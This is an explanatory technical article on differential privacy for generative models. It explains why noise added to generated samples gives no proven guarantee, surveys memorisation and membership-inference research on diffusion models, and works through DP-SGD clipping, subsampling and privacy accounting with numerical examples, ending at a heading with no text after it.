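# Why noise added to generated samples does not give differential privacy, and how DP-SGD training does

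## What does differential privacy promise, and where can the noise go?

A generative model learns the statistical patterns of a dataset and produces new records that resemble it, such as images, paragraphs, rows of a table or routes through a city. This appeals to organisations that hold personal data, because a synthetic dataset seems to let them share data without sharing anybody's record. However, a model can memorise some of its training records and reproduce them exactly or nearly so. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of the field, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception".

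Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical definition of a safe release. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing one record of its input changes the probabilities of its outputs only slightly. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced DP for servers that answer statistical questions about a confidential database. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes it as a promise from the data holder to each person in the dataset that allowing their data to be used will not affect them, whatever other information is available.

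DP limits what a release reveals because a particular person took part, but the release can still reveal facts about the population. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises a smoker's premium. The study has arguably harmed the smoker, but DP doesn't count this as a leak about the smoker because the study would have reached the same conclusion without their record.

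A deterministic procedure cannot satisfy differential privacy unless it ignores its input. Any useful procedure therefore needs randomness, which can be added at several points in a generative model.

### The route from records to samples

The private data passes through these stages:

private dataset → training → model weights → sampling → released samples

Training reads the records in batches. For each record it computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights to fit that record better, and then it updates the weights. Sampling draws new records from the finished model. Noise can enter before, during or after either step.

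| Place | What receives the noise | What a proof at that place covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The records | The noisy dataset and everything computed from it |
| During training | The gradients | Every version of the weights, and all samples |
| After training | The finished weights | The weights and all samples |
| During sampling | The model's predictions | The samples, usually up to a fixed number |
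| After sampling | The finished samples | The released samples |

A differential privacy guarantee covers anything computed from the protected output, but not the steps before it. If only the samples have a guarantee, the model's weights must not be released. In every row but the first, the organisation that trains the model also sees the raw data, so the people in the dataset have to trust it. The guarantee applies to outsiders who see what the organisation releases.

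An earlier guide, *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), offers the rule of thumb that noise added further from the data reduces usefulness less, provided the model answers only a limited number of queries. Adding noise to the raw records is hardest because it must hide each record separately, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this may leave too little signal to learn from. The most common choice is to add noise to the gradients, as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) does. The rule assumes a privacy proof for noise added at the chosen point. Post-hoc noise, which is added to samples after the model has generated them, usually lacks such a proof, even though the rule suggests it should reduce usefulness the least.

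### Neighbouring datasets and the unit of privacy

The definition compares the procedure's behaviour on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Some papers use the add-or-remove convention, where one dataset has an extra record. Others use replace-one, where both datasets have the same size but one record has a different value. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong at the same stated privacy parameters. Anyone comparing two published guarantees therefore needs to know which convention each uses.

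The unit of privacy defines what counts as one record. Suppose a bank trains a model on customers' conversations with its assistant. If the unit is a single conversation, the guarantee covers the removal of one conversation, but a customer's account number may appear in twenty. If the unit is a customer, neighbouring datasets differ in all of that customer's conversations. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend units at least as large as a user wherever possible. They concede that in practice the protection is per user account, since people share accounts or hold several.

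A guarantee for a small unit can be converted into one for a larger unit, but it becomes much weaker. An (ε, δ) guarantee per record implies a (kε, ke^(kε)δ) guarantee for a group of k records. *How to DP-fy ML* gives the example of a user with 20 records. A per-record guarantee with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a per-user guarantee with ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, and an ε of 40 gives almost no protection.

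### The inequality

A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the mechanism, the whole randomised procedure from private data to release. For a generative model, it might be the training run, with the weights as output, or the training run plus sampling, with a synthetic dataset as output. S is any event an observer might care about, such as "the release contains a route ending at this address". The probabilities describe the mechanism's random choices, not the likelihood of the data, and the definition requires no assumption about where the data came from.

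Epsilon (ε) sets the limit on the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but tells us nothing about the data. At ε = 0.1, an event can be up to about 1.11 times as likely with a given record as without it, and at ε = 1, up to about 2.72 times. The bound applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped.

Delta (δ) is the probability mass allowed to escape that bound. With δ = 0, any event that is possible under one dataset must be possible under its neighbour, but a positive δ lets a few outputs break this rule. A mechanism that publishes each record in full, independently, with probability δ satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0. On 1,000 records with δ = 1/1,000, it exposes one person per release on average. Dwork and colleagues reject this kind of "lottery" when they explain why ordinary statistical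 closeness is too weak a requirement. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below one divided by the number of records. Common mechanisms do not fail so badly. When Gaussian noise exceeds the ε bound, for example, a somewhat larger ε still holds.

### The same definition as a guessing game

Take an observer who knows both D and D′, down to the last record, and who also knows how the mechanism works. The observer sees one output and has to decide which dataset produced it. There are two ways to be wrong: a false alarm (announcing D when the truth was D′) and a missed detection (announcing D′ when the truth was D). Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible decision rule, on every neighbouring pair, satisfies

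false alarm rate + e^ε · missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε · false alarm rate + missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ

So the observer cannot make both errors rare. Adding the two lines gives a cap on success. If a fair coin chose between D and D′, the observer guesses correctly with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). With δ small enough to ignore, the limits are these:

| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Best possible success rate | Most detections at 1% false alarms |
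|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners consider values of ε below ten reasonable and reserve "strong" for values below one. Yet at ε = 10, the last row, the inequality allows this observer to be nearly certain. The only defence of such values is that real attackers are much weaker than the one in the game, since they seldom know every other record and often see only one synthetic dataset. That argument is fair but empirical, so Ponomareva and colleagues want tests of actual leakage alongside the formal guarantee.

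### Privacy loss, sensitivity and the two basic mechanisms

For a single output y, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how much more likely y is under one dataset than under its neighbour:

L(y) = ln( p(y | D) / p(y | D′) )

Here p is the probability of y, or its density when outputs are continuous. The best decision rule in the guessing game is to compute L and compare it with a threshold. If L never exceeds ε for any output and any neighbouring pair, the mechanism satisfies DP with δ = 0. If L exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-private. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that this second condition is stricter than necessary.

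To keep the privacy loss small, the noise has to be large compared with the difference one record can make. Sensitivity measures that difference. For a computed quantity f,

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring datasets, including ones that nobody will ever collect. When f has several coordinates there are two common ways to measure the distance. The L1 sensitivity, Δ₁, adds up the absolute changes in the coordinates; the L2 sensitivity, Δ₂, is the ordinary straight-line distance.

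The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) plus independent noise on each coordinate from the density

h(z) = (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b), with b = Δ₁/ε

Dwork and colleagues proved that the Laplace mechanism satisfies DP with δ = 0. Moving the centre of the Laplace density by a distance t changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(t/b). One record moves the centre by at most Δ₁ in total, so the factor is at most e^(Δ₁/b), which equals e^ε because b = Δ₁/ε.

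The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This classical formula holds only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang replace it with an exact condition, valid for any ε, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ

A computer finds the smallest σ that satisfies it.

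Suppose a city has 1,000 records, each giving the distance one resident travelled in one day, and wants to publish the mean. The raw mean has infinite sensitivity because a single record could be arbitrarily large. One 5,000 km flight, for example, moves the mean by 5 km. So the city first clips the values, replacing any distance above 100 km with 100 km. Distances can't be negative, so under replace-one the largest possible change to a record is from 0 to 100 km, and the sensitivity of the clipped mean is 100/1,000 = 0.1 km.

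With ε = 0.5, the Laplace scale is b = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 km, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.28 km. Suppose the clipped mean is 42.1 km if one resident's value is 100 km and 42.0 km if it is 0, and the city publishes 42.3 km. The densities at 42.3 are proportional to e^(−0.2/0.2) and e^(−0.3/0.2). Their ratio is e^0.5, so the privacy loss is 0.5, which equals the limit set by ε.

For Gaussian noise the city also needs a δ, and it can use 10⁻⁶, which is well below 1/1,000. The classical formula gives σ ≈ 1.06 km. Solving Balle and Wang's condition for the same ε and δ gives about 0.81 km, so roughly a quarter of the noise from the older formula is unnecessary. With σ at 0.81 km, the privacy loss between the two worst-case datasets is normally distributed with a mean near 0.008 and a standard deviation near 0.12, so it rarely comes near 0.5.

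Laplace noise is the better choice here, and it is small compared with the sampling error. If individual distances have a standard deviation of 20 km, the mean over 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 0.63 km, more than twice the privacy noise. Clipping also makes the published mean too low, because anyone who travelled further than 100 km is counted as having travelled 100 km. A higher limit would reduce this bias but require more noise.

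In high dimensions, though, the Gaussian mechanism can need much less noise than the Laplace mechanism. A vector with a million coordinates and an L2 length of 1 can have an L1 length of 1,000, so the Laplace mechanism may need noise a thousand times larger on every coordinate, while the Gaussian noise stays the same. Model gradients are vectors of this kind, which is the main reason private training uses Gaussian noise.

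### Post-processing and composition

Two theorems turn these small mechanisms into something that can protect a whole training run.

Differential privacy is preserved under **post-processing**. If M is (ε, δ)-private, then so is any computation g applied to M's output, as long as g does not use the private data again. This holds because g's result lies in a set T exactly when M's output lies in the set of values that g sends into T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality already covers it. If g uses randomness of its own, the same argument works for each fixed outcome of its coin flips, and averaging over those outcomes preserves the bound.

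The city can round 42.3 to 42 with no loss of privacy. More usefully, anyone can draw unlimited samples from a privately trained generator without weakening its guarantee. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) also applies the theorem during training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real records. Only the discriminator trains on real data, so only its gradients need noise. The generator learns from the discriminator's output, which is already private. However, the theorem holds only if later steps don't use the private data again, and it can't supply a guarantee that the first step lacked.

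Several releases from the same data reveal more together than any one of them alone. In the simplest **composition** theorem, their epsilons add, and so do their deltas. For δ = 0, this follows because the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their individual probabilities when the two mechanisms use independent randomness. The ratios of these probabilities between neighboring datasets therefore also multiply, so their logarithms, the privacy losses, add. The theorem holds even when an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

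If the city published its mean 100 times with fresh Laplace noise, an observer could average the answers and reduce the noise from 0.28 km to 0.028 km, well below the 0.1 km that one resident can contribute. Simple composition accounts for this attack by adding the ε of each release, which gives a total of 50. The same rule applies to releases by separate organisations. If two hospitals share a patient and each publishes with privacy ε, their combined guarantee for that patient is 2ε.

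For long sequences, simple addition is too pessimistic. The privacy loss of a single step can be negative as well as positive, and over many steps much of it cancels. The advanced composition theorem uses this. For k mechanisms, each (ε, δ)-private, and any extra allowance δ′ greater than 0, the total is (ε′, kδ + δ′) with

ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, addition gives a total ε of 100, while the advanced theorem, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, gives about 6.3. Kairouz and colleagues later found the tightest possible bound when only each mechanism's ε and δ are known. Programs called privacy accountants give even tighter bounds by tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss for the particular noise in use.

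### DP belongs to the procedure

Dwork and Roth describe DP as "a definition, not an algorithm". It defines a property of a procedure's behaviour over all neighbouring datasets, so a released file has no ε. For example, one procedure might ignore its input and always publish the same 1,000 invented journeys, while another copies the private dataset to the output. The first satisfies DP with ε = 0, but the second does not satisfy it for any finite ε with δ below 1. If the private dataset happened to consist of those same 1,000 journeys, both procedures would publish identical files, and no examination of the file could show which procedure produced it.

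Even a thorough search for near-copies of training records therefore cannot establish DP, because finding none in one release doesn't show what the procedure would have published on a different run or from a neighbouring dataset. An auditor can learn more by running the procedure many times on a chosen pair of neighbours, playing the guessing game and measuring both error rates. If these rates violate the two inequalities above, the claimed ε is false. But as *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains, a successful test gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss. A failed test may only mean that the auditor chose a pair of datasets whose outputs are hard to tell apart, or used a poor decision rule.

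NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a privacy software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge such claims. For an outsider to be able to check a DP claim, it has to state the mechanism, the unit of privacy, the neighbouring relation, ε and δ, and include a proof that covers every neighbouring pair.

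## Why does noise added to finished samples carry no guarantee by itself?

Adding random noise to a generated sample carries no guarantee by itself because nobody knows how much noise is enough. The city that published a noisy mean used the Laplace mechanism and scaled its noise to 0.1 km, the most that one resident could move the mean. For a generated sample, the corresponding figure is the largest change that one training record can cause in the sample, and nobody has a useful bound on it for an ordinarily trained neural network.

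### What the noise has to cover

The mechanism is training, sampling and noise together, because its input is the private dataset and its output is the noisy sample. Let r stand for every random choice in training and sampling, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. Let G(D, r) be the sample that dataset D leads to before anyone adds noise. The release is G(D, r) + Z, where Z is the noise. Suppose somebody could prove that

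‖G(D, r) − G(D′, r)‖₁ ≤ Δ

for every r and every pair of neighbouring datasets. Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε on each coordinate would then give a single sample an ε guarantee. With r fixed, this is the ordinary Laplace mechanism, so the ratio of densities is at most e^ε, and averaging over r keeps it there. A release of 1,000 samples would cost more, up to 1,000ε by simple composition.

This condition is stricter than DP requires, because DP concerns only the distribution of the samples. Two generators could have nearly the same distribution even if they produce different samples for the same r. But a proof still needs a bound on the effect of one record, and ordinary training makes that bound hard to get.

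One record changes the gradient of the first batch that contains it. That changes the weights, which changes every later gradient, including those of other people's records. Over thousands of steps these differences may shrink or grow, and without clipping there is no limit on the size of even the first one. Sampling can amplify them. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps with a neural network called a denoiser. Each step works on the output of the previous one, so a small difference in the weights may lead to a completely different image.

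In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) call the sensitivity of a neural denoiser to a single training example "intractable" and regard privacy accounting for such networks as an open problem. Their proof covers a sampler that, in the steps that use private data, replaces the network with a formula whose sensitivity they can calculate.

The proof needs an upper bound on Δ that holds over all neighbouring pairs of datasets, and experiments can't establish one. Training a model with and without a certain record and measuring how far the samples move gives only a lower bound. The only upper bound available without further analysis is the width of the whole output range, and noise on that scale usually makes the sample useless.

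*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) makes progress on simpler models. It studies private prediction, where an organisation trains a model without privacy and adds noise to each prediction. Ghitu and Wicker know of no earlier method with a finite guarantee for such a regression model when its outputs are continuous and have no known bound. Throughout training, their method tracks an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have reached if up to k records had been different. Passing these intervals through the finished model gives a range for each prediction, and the noise depends on that range. However, the method requires gradient clipping during training, and Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that their bounds apply to a limited set of models. They tested private prediction on regression tasks such as California house prices,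 which are very different from image or trajectory generation.

### Post-processing cannot create a guarantee

Adding noise to a finished sample is post-processing, which preserves any differential privacy guarantee the sample already has. If the model comes from DP training with ε = 2, its samples have ε = 2 with or without the extra noise. Ordinary training provides no proven ε, so the post-processing property doesn't show that the noisy samples are private.

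Noise added to finished samples does not harm privacy and can reduce the privacy loss, but the post-processing theorem does not quantify the reduction. The reduction depends on how much one training record can change the sample, which nobody can bound.

The rule that later steps must not use the private data again also applies after DP training. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) note in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that fine-tuning a DP-trained model on sensitive data adds to the privacy cost. A filter that deletes near-copies of training records also breaks the rule, so it would need its own privacy proof. For example, if a generator covers a whole town but never returns a point near one house, the gap suggests that a record lies there.

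### Alice's farmhouse

Suppose Alice lives in a remote farmhouse, and a generator trained on a dataset with her record emits her exact location in 1% of its samples. Without her record, every sample lies at least 5 km from her along the east–west axis. The organisation adds Laplace noise with a scale of 50 m to each coordinate of every sample. Laplace noise is unbounded, so every output is possible under both datasets, which would not be true if the noise stayed within a fixed radius.

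Take the east–west coordinate of one released sample and compare the two densities at Alice's own coordinate, y. If her record was in the training data, the 1% of samples at her location are enough to give

p(y | D) ≥ 0.01 · 1/(2 · 50)

If her record was not in the data, the noise has to carry a sample at least 5,000 m to reach y, so

p(y | D′) ≤ 1/(2 · 50) · e^(−5000/50)

The factor 1/(2 · 50) cancels, and the privacy loss is at least

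ln(0.01 · e^100) = 100 − ln 100 ≈ 95.4

A released sample lands within 50 m of Alice's coordinate with probability at least 0.63% if her record is in the data, and at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if it is not. Even with δ = 10⁻⁶, the definition of DP would require an ε above 94 to allow this difference, and practitioners rarely defend an ε above 10.

In the guessing game, an observer who sees 1,000 independent samples can check whether any of them falls in that 100 m strip. This check misses Alice's record about 0.2% of the time and almost never gives a false alarm. The noise blurs the farmhouse's position by some tens of metres until the observer averages many samples. But it doesn't hide whether Alice's record was in the training data, which is what DP is supposed to hide.

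The calculation works for other numbers too. If a generator emits a record with probability p, and without that record every sample lies at least a distance d away along one axis, Laplace noise of scale b leaves a privacy loss of at least

d/b − ln(1/p)

With p = 1%, this gives the following lower bounds:

| Noise scale b | Loss at d = 5 km | Loss at d = 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 95.4 | 995.4 |
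| 500 m | 5.4 | 95.4 |
| 5 km | no useful bound | 5.4 |

Noise of 500 m would put most points on the wrong street, but it is still too little if someone in the data lives 50 km from everyone else. An organisation cannot choose b without a limit on d.

### Evidence that generators memorise

The example assumes that the generator has memorised Alice's location. The best-known evidence that generators memorise training data comes from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training set of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and generated 500 images per caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged those images as probably memorised and compared them with the training set. They recovered 94 training images as judged by a strict distance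 measure, or 109 as judged by eye. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

Google's Imagen, a larger model, memorised more. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried and 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in the training set.

They also trained 16 models without captions, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Among about a million generated images, they found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection, by searching the training set, which an outsider could not do. Each model produced 65,536 images, so a training image that came up once had a rate of roughly one in 65,536, far below the 1% in Alice's case. Using this lower rate reduces the lower bound on Alice's privacy loss only from 95.4 to 88.9, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the rate.

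The training objective of diffusion models gives a mathematical reason to expect copying. The denoiser is trained to recover a clean image from a noisy version of it. On a finite dataset, the prediction with the lowest training loss is a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on those closest to the noisy input. When little noise remains, nearly all the weight falls on a single image, so a network that reached this optimum would produce only copies. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that, in theory, memorisation is expected when the dataset is small or when training does little to prevent overfitting.

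Newer attacks need less knowledge of the training data. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) recovers images with ordinary prompts and traces several of them to the websites they came from. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, describes an attack on models that take no captions. The attack steers these models with a classifier trained on their own output.

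*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a way to find memorized images without prompts or training data. The method starts from any image, or from pure noise, adds noise up to a chosen level, lets the model remove it, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. At suitable noise levels, the image changes until it settles on a picture that keeps coming back. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, one run settled on each of two furnished rooms for about 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search traced both rooms to templates that online shops use to display artwork, and earlier researchers had linked the same scenes to duplicated training images.

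In the same experiment, the model restored the most stable images even after noise had almost completely destroyed them. Someone who can run the model may therefore be able to remove the noise from a released sample if that sample is a memorised image.

A generator can also leak information about a record without copying it. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026), a critique of how machine learning researchers justify privacy claims, argues that audits that look for visible copies routinely miss leakage. For example, a diffusion model may reconstruct its training records with systematically lower error than other records, even when none of its samples resembles a training record. The paper also argues that rare records are more exposed than common ones. A farmhouse 5 km from the nearest other sample is a rare record.

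### Noise levels that leak, and weights without noise

If an organisation looks at its data to decide how much noise to add, with less for records in a crowd and more for isolated ones, the amount of noise can itself leak information. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) demonstrate this with the median in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*. Suppose five residents travelled 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 km, and the city matches its noise to how far changing one record could move the median of this particular dataset. No single change can move the median from 0, so the city adds no noise and publishes exactly 0.

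Now suppose the fourth resident travelled 100 km instead. The median is still 0, but changing one more record could move it to 100 km, so the city adds a lot of noise and almost certainly publishes some other number. An observer who knows the other four distances, and knows that the fourth is either 0 or 100 km, can tell from any non-zero answer that it is 100 km. The median is 0 in both cases, so only the difference in noise reveals the record. Nissim and colleagues conclude that the noise level must change only slightly between neighbouring datasets.

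The same problem arises if an organisation increases the noise until its samples pass a similarity test. A common test, distance to closest record, compares how close the synthetic records are to the training data with how close a separate set of real records is. The test uses the private data, so the noise level at which the samples first pass also depends on that data. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely only on such tests, and that leading companies show clients the exact scores. Those scores are also computed from the private data and released without protection.

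Adding noise to the samples also leaves the model's weights unprotected. Anyone who has the weights can generate samples without the noise or attack the model directly. Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained on CIFAR-10 with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. They added noise to an image and measured how well the model predicted that noise, since models do this better for images they were trained on. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their best attack detected 44% of the training images. By the guessing-game inequality, a training procedure with those error rates has an ε of at least about 6, if δ is negligible.

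This matters more now that companies sell access to models. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that early vendors typically produced one synthetic dataset and discarded the model, whereas newer products let customers query or adapt it. A company can add noise on its own servers to the outputs it returns for queries, but customers who download the model can generate outputs without that noise.

### What a missing proof leaves open

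A particular noisy release may still not leak, because the generator may happen to be stable, meaning that one record barely changes the distribution of its samples. Suppose Alice lived in an apartment block, and her neighbours' records already led the generator to emit the block's location in 1% of samples. Adding her record might raise the rate to 1.01%. The privacy loss at that location would then be about 0.01, even without noise.

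Many records may be in this position. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered none. Most of the images they recovered elsewhere had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, although they had deliberately searched among duplicated images. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps, and stopping training early may help too. Bonnaire and colleagues, whose results Sharma and Martiniani summarise, found that diffusion models learn to produce good images before they begin to memorise. The time until memorisation grows roughly in proportion to dataset size, while the time needed to produce good images stays about the same.

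So an organisation with a large dataset, no duplicates and a short training run could release noisy samples that reveal very little about most people. It still couldn't state an ε for those samples, because ε has to hold for the most exposed record in any possible dataset.

Failed attacks are also weak evidence of stability. Cheng and colleagues ran an existing membership inference attack on a denoiser trained on all of CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 51%, while random guessing gives 50%. Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained on half of CIFAR-10 and detected 71% of the training images at a 1% false alarm rate. They had trained extra models with and without each image to measure its effect. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but someone who ran only the weaker attack could easily have concluded that models trained on CIFAR-10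 leak almost nothing.

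## How does DP-SGD bound what a model can reveal?

The amount of noise needed to make a generated sample private depends on how much one training record can change that sample, and nobody can bound that change for an ordinarily trained network. DP-SGD adds noise during training instead, to a sum of gradients, because the training code can limit how much one record changes that sum. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu et al., 2016) describes the version now in general use.

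### One step of training

Before training starts, the organisation chooses a sampling rate q, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and a number of steps T. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. Every record enters with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C by replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
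4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide the noisy sum by a fixed number, such as the expected batch size, and use the result to update the weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights, C is 1, and the batch contains three records:

| Gradient | Length | Scaled by | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.4) |
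| (2, 0) | 2 | 1/2 | (1, 0) |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 1/10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.7, 1.2). Without the record whose gradient had length 10, they add up to (1.3, 0.4), so removing that record moves the sum by exactly 1. Without clipping, removing it would move the sum by 10, and removing another record might move the sum by 1,000.

For any record, the sum with the record minus the sum without it is the record's clipped gradient, which is never longer than C. The L2 sensitivity of the sum is therefore C under the add-or-remove convention. Under the replace-one convention it is 2C, because the new gradient can point in the opposite direction to the old one.

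The argument requires each gradient to depend on only one record. Batch normalisation, a common network layer, breaks this requirement because it rescales each record using averages over the whole batch. Removing one record changes those averages, and so changes the gradients of all the other records.

With the noise added, two neighbouring datasets produce Gaussian distributions with the same spread and centres at most C apart. An observer can distinguish them only along the line between their centres, where the noise has standard deviation σC. The privacy of a step therefore depends on σ, but not on C or the number of weights.

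One record also changes the weights, and through them every later gradient, which makes ordinary training hard to analyse. The proof for DP-SGD avoids this problem by treating all the noisy sums as public. If two runs, one on D and one on D′, have produced the same noisy sums so far, their weights are identical, so every shared record has the same gradient in both. If both runs then draw the same shared records for the next batch, their sums before noise is added differ by at most one clipped gradient. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole run as a series of noisy sums, each of which may depend on the earlier ones. Composition theorems allow this dependence.

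### Why random batches help

A record has no effect on a step if it isn't in the batch, and an observer doesn't know which records are. Let P₀ be the probability of some event when the record is absent from the batch, and P₁ the probability when it is present. If the noisy sum is (ε, δ)-private, then P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ. With random batches, the probability of the event on the dataset that contains the record is

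(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀ + qδ

So the step satisfies DP with parameters ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and qδ, and the same parameters cover the comparison in the other direction. This effect is called amplification by subsampling. With q = 0.005, for example, subsampling reduces a step's ε from 1 to about 0.0086. The organisation can therefore use much less noise for the same overall guarantee.

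### Adding up 10,000 steps

For example, an organisation trains on 50,000 records for 10,000 steps, with an expected batch size of 256 and σ = 1. The batch size is realistic, since *SoK* (2026), a review of private collaborative learning, cites a rule that the best size is roughly the square root of the number of records, which here is 224. The sampling rate is 256/50,000 = 0.00512, so each record enters about 51 batches on average. The organisation wants a total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ under add-or-remove adjacency.

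Simple and advanced composition both give a total ε above 6,000, even after amplification. They use only the ε and δ of each step, so their totals must cover the worst privacy loss those values allow at every step. But the record is absent from 99.5% of batches, and most steps have a privacy loss close to zero.

Abadi and colleagues solved this problem with the moments accountant. For a chosen λ > 0, it computes κ(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λL), where L is the privacy loss of one step. Each step uses fresh randomness, so these logarithms add up over the run. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total loss exceeds ε is at most e^(Tκ(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ gives

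ε = (T · κ(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

For Poisson batches, in which each record enters independently, and for a whole number λ,

κ(λ) = ln Σ (λ+1 choose k) · (1 − q)^(λ+1−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/2σ²)

where k runs from 0 to λ + 1. In this run the best whole number is λ = 6, which gives κ ≈ 0.00102. Over 10,000 steps that comes to 10.2, and ln(1/δ) is 11.5, so ε = 21.7/6 ≈ 3.62. Later accountants express the same moments as Rényi differential privacy and convert them to ε and δ more tightly. The improved conversion gives about 3.14.

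Numerical accountants are more precise because they use the whole distribution of the privacy loss. They compute it for one step on a fine grid, then combine 10,000 copies with the fast Fourier transform. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that open-source accountants can now do this for DP-SGD to arbitrary accuracy. For this run, a precise numerical accountant would give an ε no higher than 3.14.

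There is also a short formula that needs no program. The total loss is a sum of many small, independent losses, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use this to approximate the whole run by a single Gaussian mechanism in which one record moves the centre by μ standard deviations:

μ = q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

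Here μ = 0.00512 × 100 × 1.31 ≈ 0.67. Putting this value into Balle and Wang's exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism gives ε ≈ 2.8.

| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Proven upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or advanced composition | over 6,000 | Yes |
| Moments accountant | 3.62 | Yes |
| Rényi accountant, newer conversion | 3.14 | Yes |
| Central-limit formula | 2.8 | No |

The formula is exact only in the limit where the number of steps T grows and the sampling rate q shrinks while Tq² approaches a fixed value, as described in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026). *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) points out that for a finite run, the formula gives an approximation, not a strict upper bound.

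The error can be large. Chua and colleagues analyse a run with σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps and a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the central-limit formula gives an ε of about 0.28, while a numerical accountant gives 1.96. With so little noise, the few steps that include the record can each have a very large privacy loss, and the normal approximation does not capture these losses. An organisation should therefore claim the figure from an accountant with a proven bound. For the run with 50,000 records, that is 3.14, or any lower figure proven with a numerical accountant, but not 2.8.

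The value of μ is still useful for understanding the risk. If ε = 3.14 were the only guarantee, the observer in the guessing game could be right 96% of the time. A Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.67 limits the observer to about 63%. Gomez and colleagues argue that a single pair of ε and δ is incomplete and potentially misleading. They propose reporting μ instead, using a numerical accountant to compute a proven bound on it.

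### From noisy sums to any number of samples

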